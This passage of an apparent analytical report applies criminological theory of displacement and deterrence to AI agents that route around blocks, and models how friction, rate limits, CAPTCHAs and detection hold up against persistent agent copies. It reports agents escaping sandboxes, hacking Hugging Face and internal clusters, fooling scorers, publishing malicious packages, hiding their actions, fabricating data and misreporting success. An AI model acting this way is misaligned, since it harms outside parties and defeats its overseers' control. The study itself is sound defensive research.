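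Rates in ordinary use also seem low but not negligible. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% and severe misreporting of success in a similar share. Such figures may be too low. The UK AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as minimum estimates, because an automated monitor can miss cases.

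Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat. Developers therefore have to test how an agent responds to a block, because they can't infer this from how well it does its job.

### Self-control and deterrence

In one influential theory of crime, offenders tend to be the opposite of persistent agents. In 1990, Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi attributed crime largely to low self-control, which leads people to act on impulse and prefer quick, easy rewards. Safeguards that cause delay make sense on this view, because an impulse may pass while the offender waits.

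Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that the theory fits agents badly because agents have been persistent rather than impulsive. Single agents worked for many hours, and groups kept going for days. Lemieux and Abouzeid don't think this refutes the theory, which was only ever about people, but they conclude that a version for machines would have to explain persistence instead of impulsiveness.

The reported cases may exaggerate how persistent agents are. An agent that stops when blocked causes no incident, so nobody reports it. Even without any instruction against cheating, the models Kouremetis and colleagues tested made no detected attempt to cheat on two-thirds of the tasks. The evidence shows that agents can persist far longer than an impulsive person, but not that they usually do.

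Deterrence is also difficult to apply to agents. It works on people who expect a punishment and want to avoid it. Ending an agent's run takes away nothing it has been shown to value, and another copy can start from the same point a second later. Lemieux and Abouzeid found nothing in the incidents that corresponds to classical deterrence.

The puzzle experiment seems to contradict them. Models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks when given no instruction about cheating, 18.6% when told to solve the puzzle legitimately, and 8.5% when a sterner version of that instruction announced monitoring and threatened automatic failure. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.2% to zero.

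The threat may not have caused the additional fall, because the sterner version also listed the forbidden acts in more detail, which removed excuses. The milder instruction contained no threat and produced more than half of the total reduction. Automatic failure also isn't much like prison, because it means a cheated answer won't count as success, which changes the task and doesn't require fear. Warnings did not work on every model. Qwen3 Coder Next tried to cheat on 17.4% of tasks under all three versions.

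Rejecting one agent's cheating seems to have a limited effect on other agents. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Fewer cheated than when the reviewer accepted it, but they could still see how the cheat worked. Among American hijackers, by contrast, Holden found that failed attempts inspired no further ones. The hijackers could see what had happened to the people who failed, while the agents saw only that the work was rejected.

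Punishment during training is more powerful because it changes the model, but it can change the wrong thing. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to "restrictive deterrence", in which offenders respond to the threat of punishment by changing how they offend. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, models penalized for writing down an intention to misbehave hid the intention and kept misbehaving. The comparison is about the resulting behavior and doesn't imply that models fear penalties as offenders fear arrest.

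Sanctions can still influence the people around an agent. A developer who expects a fine has a reason to set a budget or repair a sandbox, even though the agent itself has no reason to care.

### Which findings carry over

The human findings about opportunity and setting carry over best to AI agents because they depend on a reachable target and an open route, and depend little on what the offender feels. The need to be specific carries over for the same reason. A defender has to know which routes lead to a particular file or system, just as Clarke had to distinguish burglars who wanted cash from those who wanted televisions.

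Findings that depend on human fatigue or fear do not apply to tireless agents. The joyriders who gave up when cars became harder to steal are a poor guide to how an agent that can try all night will behave. Metal detectors would have prevented far fewer hijackings if every failed hijacker could have returned the next morning. An agent's unfamiliarity with a method is also a weak defence where the method is public, although it may still offer some protection in private systems.

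The size of displacement among agents is largely untested, so neither the 26% of human tests that showed displacement nor a figure close to 100% is a sound forecast. The puzzle experiment offers a first clue. Under the sternest warning, searches for published answers fell from 161 tasks to 25, while attempts to find answers in the test's surroundings rose from 15 to 20. Seven models used the second route for the first time.

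Even if displacement caused the entire rise, it offset less than 4% of the fall. With the warning, the models also solved more puzzles honestly, so some of the effort probably went into permitted work. That counts against the strongest version of the pessimist's conclusion. But each model attempted each puzzle only once under each set of instructions, and a rise of five could be chance. The warning also prohibited both routes rather than slowing them, so the experiment measured obedience more than the effect of friction.

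A better test would give agents the same task, randomly assign them to have one route open, slowed or closed, and count how often they used a second forbidden route that stayed available. The same design could test for diffusion of benefits, in which a safeguard also reduces misuse of routes it doesn't cover. People often overestimate how far a safeguard extends. An agent that checks every route would not make that mistake, but one that stops after its first refusal might.

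Until someone runs such tests, the pessimist's conclusion should be narrower. Friction that deters people is likely to divert an agent to another route if the agent is willing to break the rule, can find and use that route, and has enough budget left to try it.

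## What AI agents did when a route was blocked

The closest thing to such a test so far is a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents met an obstacle and continued by another route. Detailed accounts exist for four groups of these incidents. Nearly all the incidents happened during training or testing, often with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how agents usually behave.

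### OpenAI's agents and their message board

The largest incident began with a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI reports that the agent spent a long time looking for another solution, and tried and failed to get online through a shared service that supplied agents with software. Four days later, an agent missing a different file used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

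Heavy use by the agents overloaded the service, which went down on 4 July. Engineers closed the flaws they had found and switched to a fresh copy of the service, which also erased the board. On 8 July, agents in a new round of tests created another board by a different method. Lemieux and Abouzeid put the gap at four days, counting from the outage. The gap was two days counting from 6 July, when the fresh copy replaced the old one, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

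The new tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the board. Most of the others probably never found it, so they didn't necessarily decline to use it.

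Many of the agents that joined the board had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. Hundreds of them worked on ways to fool this scorer. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find out how the scorer worked.

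OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes they already had. Because they believed in a safeguard that didn't exist, they broke into another company instead of just cheating on the test, which would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI. Property marking in the Welsh villages reduced burglary because burglars believed in it, but here a false belief about a safeguard seems to have caused malign displacement, even though the original route was open.

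The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. A few responded by waiting, and one told the others that the route no longer worked.

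From 13 July, agents attacked OpenAI's internal systems again, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests. The timing is consistent with agents returning to OpenAI's systems because they were locked out of Hugging Face, but the lockout may not have been the cause, because agents had already attacked OpenAI's systems in June.

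### Anthropic's single agents

The single agents that worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours were Claude models, in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. In each run, the agent had to retrieve a secret from a fictional organisation's computer. The agent was told it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment, built by an outside partner, left the connection open.

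In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package in a public repository, expecting its target to install it from there. Publishing required an account, which required an email address. According to Anthropic, the agent tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and then briefly tried to find money to pay for one. Eventually it found an email provider that the repository had not blocked.

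The sign-up checks were friction. In the transcript, the agent began looking for an email address around its 85th action and published the package around its 1,400th, which roughly shows how much the checks slowed it. A person might well have given up long before that. If the session had ended after 1,000 actions, the delay would have prevented publication.

Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that examine new software in isolation. One of these systems leaked access details, which the agent used to enter a company's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour, and the agent was preparing another package when its session ran out.

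The other three incidents took different courses:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name. It attacked the company in four separate runs, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but reasoned that anything it could reach was part of the exercise.
- **An internal research model** broke into accounts belonging to outsiders, and stopped once it concluded that they were real.
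- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In the Opus 4.6 case, the blocked route seems to have been the way out. In the Opus 4.7 case, the agent misjudged what the exercise covered and so went to the wrong target, which doesn't look like displacement.

### The UK tests and the failed downloads

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), comparing the cases, notes that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge with the developers' safety filters off. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that both actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, which lets readers work out the number of runs for each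 model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A result of zero in 44 runs is reassuring but still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. General network monitoring eventually revealed the unusual traffic, but nobody had been watching the agents in real time with tools built for that.

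Some prompts contained mistakes that left the agent with no permitted solution. But some agents behaved the same way when their instructions were correct, so this was not simply another case of a blocked route.

The agents in the fourth group were doing much more ordinary work. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found three occasions between 25 May and 21 June when agents sent to fetch data failed to retrieve it normally and began testing the provider's website for security weaknesses. Shared targets, tactics and timing link two of these occasions to OpenAI's agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that none of the probes succeeded.

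In one of these cases, the agent's request to a public statistics site failed because it was malformed, not because a safeguard blocked it. In another, a security service blocked a download from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent probed the site minutes later, then obtained the same public file from a less protected agency server.

An OpenAI model had to find county earnings data in May. After ordinary retrieval failed, it searched for someone else's access key and logged in with one, but still couldn't get the data. It then made up nine figures and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website. In criminological terms, the agent changed the offence as well as the method, from unauthorised access to fabrication. Blocking every way into the data would not have prevented the fabrication.

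### How Lemieux and Abouzeid coded the incidents

Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents, including these. They included only incidents that became public between February and September 2026 and had a first-hand source, such as a developer's disclosure, a government report or a victim's account. They excluded misuse directed by people and incidents known only from the press. Each author coded every incident independently, and then they settled their disagreements.

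For each incident, the researchers recorded what the agent did, which rule it broke and whose rule it was, who could see the action at the time, and whether a responsible person could have overruled it. They then compared the incidents with the indicators that 11 families of criminological theory predict.

They also rated separately how confident they were that an AI agent performed the act and how confident they were in the explanation for it. This distinction is useful because a log can show that an agent went to a second server without showing that the block on the first one caused it to. Confidence that an agent was responsible is high for most entries in their summary, but confidence in the explanation is high for only one, an academic experiment on pricing.

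For this reason they call some sequences "displacement-like". They give three examples: the rebuilt message board, the edited history in the UK tests, and the switch to another server after the blocked download. They claim only that the incidents fit the pattern the theory describes, which is the weakest of their three levels of support. The strongest level would require evidence that distinguishes displacement from other explanations.

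The download is the clearest of the three examples because a single agent was blocked and soon got the same file elsewhere. The outcome was fairly harmless, since the file was public.

The edited history is a weaker example of an agent changing its method, because the agent was hiding what it had done on its existing route. Only the idea of returning under another name resembles such a change.

The message board is the most striking example and probably the hardest to interpret. Engineers erased it as a side effect of repairs, and the leaders of that response had not understood its significance, so nobody had set out to stop the agents communicating. The agents that built the new board were new runs, although the main model had been in training while the earlier board existed. Similarly, in the market for attack-for-hire websites, newcomers may replace operators who have gone. The model may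 have learned the habit in training, but an agent that had never seen a message board might also have thought of one.

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an OpenAI agent that tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then got out through the shared software service. Lemieux and Abouzeid don't list this sequence as displacement, but it may be a better example than any of the examples above, because the safeguard was intentional and the agent and its goal stayed the same.

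### Misconfiguration, impossible tasks and rewards

Three simpler explanations could account for much of this behaviour. One is that faulty environments allowed the agents to go out of bounds. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had grouped together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's had a connection by mistake, and the UK agents had one intentionally.

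Opus 4.7's attack on the wrong company fits this explanation well. Anthropic also believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the partner had isolated the environments properly, which is very likely true. But this only partly competes with displacement as an explanation, because displacement requires an adjacent route. A faulty environment explains why the second route was open, but not why an agent that had failed on one route went looking for another.

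The most striking figures support a second explanation, that the tasks were badly designed. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

This difference suggests that agents go elsewhere when the permitted route is closed, but some of it may arise because agents with unsolved tasks had more time to find the board. An agent that solves its task in an hour stops, while one with an impossible task can run for days. OpenAI also found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent did.

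Bad task design also can't explain everything. In the UK tests, some agents broke the rules even though they could have completed the task as intended. The ExploitGym instructions were clear that only the specified flaw counted, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope.

The third explanation is that training rewarded agents for their score, regardless of how they achieved it. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Rewards like this help explain why the main model in the Hugging Face attack probed more often as its training progressed. On this view, the agent takes whatever route it expects to score best, and a block affects that choice only by removing the permitted route from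 the options.

Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that reward alone explains the Hugging Face attack at least as well as the theories they prefer. This explanation is close to the reasoning behind displacement, since a card fraudster who moves to online fraud is also choosing the most profitable route that remains. Unlike displacement, it implies that agents should take forbidden shortcuts whenever these are easier, even when the permitted route works.

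OpenAI says that most cheating in training consisted of simple shortcuts, such as looking up answers. It also says that agents probed their surroundings particularly often when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Most likely, rewards taught agents to look for other routes, and blocks affected when they did so. But the finding about probing comes from a review of past logs, and tasks with broken tools may have differed from the others in other ways.

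Some agents on the message board ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, which doesn't fit a simple pursuit of their own scores. Wijk and colleagues quote several that described this as helping their peers. Many of the agents that took these risks believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. OpenAI suspects that training in teamwork had carried over to a setting where teamwork was not allowed.

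Researchers also disagree about how surprising this behaviour is. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that agents built to find security flaws had done what people asked of them, in flawed or permissive environments. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied, in effect, that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes because they looked useful. Mitchell's argument is convincing for the security exercises, but less so for the agents that Transluce found, because nobody had asked them to hack anything.

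### Agents that refused or stopped

Some agents declined to use a forbidden route. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that found the message board, judged the attack unethical and stayed out of it. But of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in.

Other agents ruled out one method but continued with different ones. One agent considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset through a system the group had broken into, and asked the board for approval. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. Both stayed in the group, which was breaking into Hugging Face.

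No agent is known to have warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some saw no way to report the problem, and others treated the message board as the authority to consult.

Anthropic's research model stopped by itself, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would usually stop or attack.

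Anthropic used the same method on Mythos 5, and one of these experiments comes close to measuring displacement. When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the agent was connected to a live machine on the public internet, it never went on to publish the package by its original route. In 22% of the reruns, it instead looked for a simulated place to publish, where publishing would have been harmless. Less explicit evidence that the internet was real made the agent more likely to acknowledge that it was real but hardly changed what it did.

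The experiment is weak evidence of how agents respond to a barrier, because the added line changed what the agent had reason to believe but left the route open. Other changes to the information agents received also affected their behaviour. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In each of those runs, the newer model had first stated, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. The rate on the real internet could therefore be lower than 30% if recognizing the simulation made the models more willing to act, or higher if suspecting a test made them behave better.

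### Selection and missing comparisons

Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection contains only failures that someone noticed and disclosed. It has no comparison group of agents that stopped when blocked, so it can't be used to estimate how often blocks work.

Which incidents become public also depends on who looks for them and who publishes them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 mostly earlier cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, includes 21 from Anthropic's published safety documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference reflects how much each company had published more than whose agents behaved worse. The compilers chose another 18 from a larger number in their own tests, picking those they found most interesting.

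Companies also miss cases in their own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A wider search of roughly 481 million found nothing else as serious. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of agents that were blocked and had another route open, which nobody has counted. The 481 million total can't be used instead, because most of those agents probably had no internet connection and many may never have met an obstacle.

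The number of runs is known only for the UK tests, and even there it isn't clear how many of the 122 agents had no permitted solution. Without such figures, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, had to assume the probabilities in their simulation of the Hugging Face case.

The number of agents in that case also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and they read one another's messages, so the 700 attackers are much closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

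The agents' motives are also uncertain. OpenAI emphasises the search for answers, while Wijk and colleagues think that most agents wanted to learn about the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, so most of them fit both accounts. Wijk and colleagues got these counts by having AI agents read the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

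The most serious gap is that nobody compared the same task with and without the block. Suppose a million agents fetch data, retrieval fails for 100,000 of them, and 1% of all agents probe a website for reasons unrelated to failure. About 1,000 agents would then both fail to retrieve data and probe a website by coincidence. Someone who searched the logs for that combination would find many apparent cases of displacement.

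In the Australian case, the probe came minutes after the block, which makes coincidence unlikely. But nobody knows how many other agents hit a similar block and just reported that they couldn't get the file.

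## When friction fails and when it still works

We can calculate which kinds of friction should fail once attempts take little effort, even where incident records can't show how well friction works on agents. Safeguards that websites already use offer a rough check on these calculations.

The security firm TrustedSec argues in *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* that AI's main advantage to attackers is letting them repeat attempts with almost no effort. Most attempts will still fail, but failure matters less when it is so easy to try again.

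### Many attempts at a small chance

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a thousand, a person who gives up after 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of success. If a thousand copies of an agent make five attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%, even though each copy gives up sooner than the person.

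Real attempts are rarely independent. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to try the same things first and overlook the same things. They also face the same safeguard, so if it lacks the weakness they are looking for, they will all fail.

Ten websites might have safeguards that look identical from outside. At nine of them, a certain model can find no weakness, while the tenth site's safeguard fails once in every 100 attempts on average. The average chance per attempt is still one in a thousand, but an agent that faces one of these sites at random now benefits from repeated attempts only if it gets the tenth.

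| Attempts | Chance of success if attempts are independent | Chance of success if one site in ten is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10% |

The two columns are almost the same at 20 attempts, so a defender who runs a short test can't tell which situation applies. At 5,000 attempts they differ enormously. Correlation protects most of the sites but not the tenth, and an attacker who doesn't care which site to enter can try all ten.

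People who use models to search for flaws try to reduce this correlation. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of Mythos Preview to concentrate on a different file, because otherwise the copies might have found the same flaw hundreds of times. TrustedSec describes a researcher who used four agents to find a serious flaw in the publishing software WordPress. He required them to take different approaches and to keep going when the first approaches failed. Instructions like these make repeated attempts somewhat more independent.

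### Friction as a price

Friction can deter an attacker by raising the expected cost of success above the value of the prize. That expected cost is *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of each attempt and *p* is its probability of success. If *p* = 0.001, success costs $50,000 on average at $50 an attempt and $2,000 at $2 an attempt. If the prize is worth $10,000, the safeguard deters an attacker who pays $50 an attempt, but one who pays $2 can expect to come out $8,000 ahead.

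An attack is worthwhile when an attempt costs less than *p* times the value of the prize, which is $10 in this example. If the cost fell from $50 to $11, a rational attacker would still stay away, but a further fall to $9 would make the attack worthwhile. Friction of this kind can therefore seem to work for years while attempts get cheaper, and then fail after one more small drop in price.

For an agent that doesn't weigh costs at all, the price matters only because it determines how many attempts the budget will buy. With $200, an agent can make four attempts at $50 each, for a 0.4% chance of success, or 100 attempts at $2 each, for a 9.5% chance. If there is no spending limit and the attempts are independent, success becomes almost certain at either price.

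### Proof-of-work against spam

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a computer should have to solve a puzzle for each email it sends. Such a puzzle, known as proof-of-work, takes a lot of calculation to solve but very little to check. An ordinary sender would hardly notice a few seconds of computing per email, but a spammer sending millions would run out of computing time.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would need to be. They estimated that one spamming computer cost about $1 a day to run. Spammers charged advertisers around 0.005 cents per message, so each machine had to send 20,000 messages a day to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would limit each machine to that number.

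But much spam advertised high-margin products, and advertisers could probably afford to pay 20 times as much per message. At that price, the puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds to make spam unprofitable, after allowing for the spammer's wages.

Spammers could also avoid doing the calculations themselves by using other people's infected computers. If they controlled a million of these, each puzzle would have to take almost six minutes to hold spam down to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, so it would have needed nearly six hours of calculation to send them.

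The scheme would have been harder on people who sent more email than average. Laurie and Clayton examined the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that it would have hindered between 5% and 13% of them, depending on the difficulty of the puzzle. Such a scheme works only if the limit that stops a spammer is far above what ordinary people send, and here the limit was only four to eight times the average.

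CircleID, a website about the internet industry, later reported that Dwork agreed that hijacked computers had made the scheme unusable. It also described how two other researchers, Camp and Liu, tried to rescue the idea by adding a reputation system. A computer sending mail for the first time was at least 95% likely to be sending spam, so the system could give new senders harder puzzles than established ones. That might work, but most of the protection would come from knowing who the sender was.

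### Proof-of-work against AI crawlers

Proof-of-work returned in January 2025, when the developer Xe Iaso released Anubis. Amazon's web crawler, which downloads pages automatically, had overloaded Iaso's server. Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before a website opens. Many open-source software projects adopted it to keep out crawlers that collect material for AI companies.

The puzzles that Anubis sets take very little computing power to solve. Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, assumed that 11,508 websites used the program, one for each person who had marked it as a favourite on GitHub. A puzzle at the standard setting takes about 65,000 simple calculations, and solving it gives access to a site for a week. A small, free cloud computer from Google could do about two million of these calculations per second, so it could solve the puzzles for every site in about six minutes.

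Making the puzzles harder doesn't help much. If they were a thousand times harder, the same free computer would need about 100 of the 168 hours in a week to solve them. A visitor with an equally fast computer would wait about half a minute at each new site, and someone with an old phone would probably wait much longer. Ormandy similarly complains that the existing puzzles cost an AI company almost nothing and mostly burden people with weak devices.

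Still, Anubis seems to have kept many crawlers out, at least for a while. Iaso's *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* (2025) explains that the most common crawlers couldn't run the puzzle's code, and that the program lets in any crawler that solves the puzzle. The need for a modern browser was therefore a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation. In August 2025 Codeberg, a site that hosts software projects, reported that many AI crawlers could now solve the puzzles, although it credited Anubis with months of useful protection.

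Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, confirmed this pattern. They built test websites with different defences and sent 12 automated tools, including six AI agents, to visit them. Anubis stopped all three simple programs that download pages without a browser, but none of the agents or browser-based tools.

Operators whose crawlers switch to a full browser pay more for each page, so a little friction remains. It may discourage someone who wants to copy millions of pages of modest value, but it is very unlikely to matter to an agent that needs one file.

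### CAPTCHAs and puzzles for models

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten types of CAPTCHA. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%, while the weakest model solved 9%. The models did worse on cluttered pages, and worse still when the test also checked whether they had clicked and dragged plausibly.

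Newer models than these already exist, and even these can get through after a few failures if a website keeps offering new puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved only 25% of the puzzles that required clicking on icons in a certain order, but at that rate it would need only four attempts on average to solve one.

AI systems can also solve CAPTCHAs cheaply. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) puts the cost of one earlier system at $2.40 per 100 solved CAPTCHAs. A cost of 2.4 cents each might still deter someone who posts millions of nearly worthless advertisements, but not someone who expects to gain a dollar from a false account.

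Whether a puzzle stops an agent on a working website depends as much on the agent as on the puzzle. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, one open-source CAPTCHA stopped most of the agents. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence, though Claude for Chrome did so with only one of the two models the researchers tried. When an agent failed, the researchers told it to change its behaviour if blocked. This did not improve the overall success rate, which suggests that persistence adds little when an agent lacks the ability to pass.

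A check by the web company Cloudflare kept ChatGPT Agent on a verification page indefinitely. The agent sometimes gave up and sometimes looked for another way in, so a long wait can stop an agent, but not reliably.

*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes word puzzles designed to make models expensive to run by forcing them to generate a lot of text before they can answer. Solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as creating them, and a website could raise or lower the cost of solving them by adjusting their difficulty.

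On a test website, an AI agent solved all of the puzzles in two to five minutes, while human volunteers took 11 minutes and solved only some. On a page meant for people, this friction would therefore hinder people more than agents. It makes more sense on a connection that only software uses, where no person has to wait.

### Rate limits and lockouts

A rate limit restricts how many attempts anyone can make in a given time, without trying to tell people from machines, so an agent gains nothing from its speed. TrustedSec includes rate limits and account lockouts among the controls that still work at machine speed. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible as long as the limit covers all the attempts that matter.

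Many rate limits don't cap an agent's total attempts because they apply to each account separately. Suppose a website allows each account five attempts an hour, and each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success. An agent with one account can make 120 attempts a day, which gives it about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. With 42 accounts, it can make 5,040 attempts, and its chance rises above 99%. Kumar and colleagues warn that large numbers of false accounts can overwhelm rate limits.

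Limits on the number of requests from each internet address have the same weakness. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, one cloud-based agent appeared to come from 34 different networks and another from 35. A bot that swamped one software project's website in 2025 averaged 1.2 requests per address, so a limit of two requests per address would have blocked very few of its requests.

A defender can instead limit the total number of attempts on whatever it wants to protect. If a payroll record accepts 120 attempts a day in total, an agent gains nothing by using more accounts or addresses. But an attacker can use up the allowance and lock out the record's rightful users. A shared limit is therefore easier to justify when people seldom need access, or when there is another way to verify their identity.

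Even a shared limit only delays success if nothing else happens. At 120 independent attempts a day, the chance of at least one success reaches 97% after 30 days. The delay is valuable if somebody notices the attempts and stops them in that time.

### Delay, detection and response

People who design safes and vaults have long judged delay by whether it gives guards enough time to respond. If burglars need 30 minutes to drill through a safe, the safe is strong enough when an alarm goes off within a minute and guards arrive ten minutes later. The security writer Winn Schwartau applied the same rule to computers, saying that protection time must exceed detection time plus response time. Without an alarm, burglars can keep drilling until they get in, and a stronger safe only delays them.

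In Anthropic's most serious incident, the sign-up checks held up the agent for roughly 1,300 actions, but nobody used the delay to stop the run.

Agents can also shorten the protection time by working in parallel. If 100 copies can split a 40-hour task equally, they will finish in 24 minutes. A company that needs an hour to notice and respond would have time to stop one agent but not 100. Extra copies don't shorten a fixed wait, because there is no work to divide. If a bank holds every large transfer for 24 hours, a thousand copies of an agent have to wait as long as one person.

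Detection can do more than set a deadline. Suppose an attempt that fails has a chance *d* of exposing the agent, and exposure ends all further attempts. The agent can then try again only if the attempt fails and nobody detects it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Adding up its chances of success on the first attempt, the second and so on gives an overall chance of:

*p* ÷ (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

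With *p* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.01, the agent's chance of success is about 9%. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so persistence can't raise the chance above this. On average, the agent either succeeds or is detected after about 91 attempts, and it is usually detected. With *d* at 0.1, the agent's chance falls to about 1%, and with *d* at 0.001 it rises to 50%.

Friction is more effective when combined with detection. Without detection, halving *p* only makes a tireless agent try twice as many times. When *d* = 0.01, halving *p* roughly halves the agent's overall chance of success, because each extra attempt is another chance to be caught.

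The result depends on the strong assumption that detecting one copy stops every copy. If each detection stops only the copy responsible, every copy has its own 9% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds would then be 61% with ten copies and 99% with 50. Operators therefore need to be able to suspend a whole group of agents, or the credentials they share, when one of them triggers an alarm.

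The formula also assumes that the response is immediate. If agents manage 1,000 more attempts between the alarm and the shutdown, their overall chance of success rises from 9% to about 67%. If a rate limit allows only ten more attempts before the shutdown, it rises to just 10%. The rate limit would eventually fail by itself, but in this example it makes the alarm useful.

Assuming a constant value of *d* is also optimistic, because a monitor that misses a method once may miss it every time. If the monitor can't detect a fifth of the methods that agents might use, the overall chance of success would be about 27%. For an agent that picks one of those undetected methods, persistence works as well as it would with no monitor.

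Some evidence suggests that websites can detect agents. Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish every agent they tested from a human visitor by combining information about its network connection, its requests and its browser. Modes intended to disguise agents often made them easier to spot. However, the researchers knew in advance which visits came from which tools, and an operator who learned what revealed an agent could change it. Detecting an agent also doesn't show that it is doing something wrong, since many agents visit websites for legitimate reasons.

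### Approval prompts and switched-off safeguards

The most common check on a coding agent is a request for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. People who see many requests start approving them without paying much attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command partway through a coding session and recorded whether the tester approved it.

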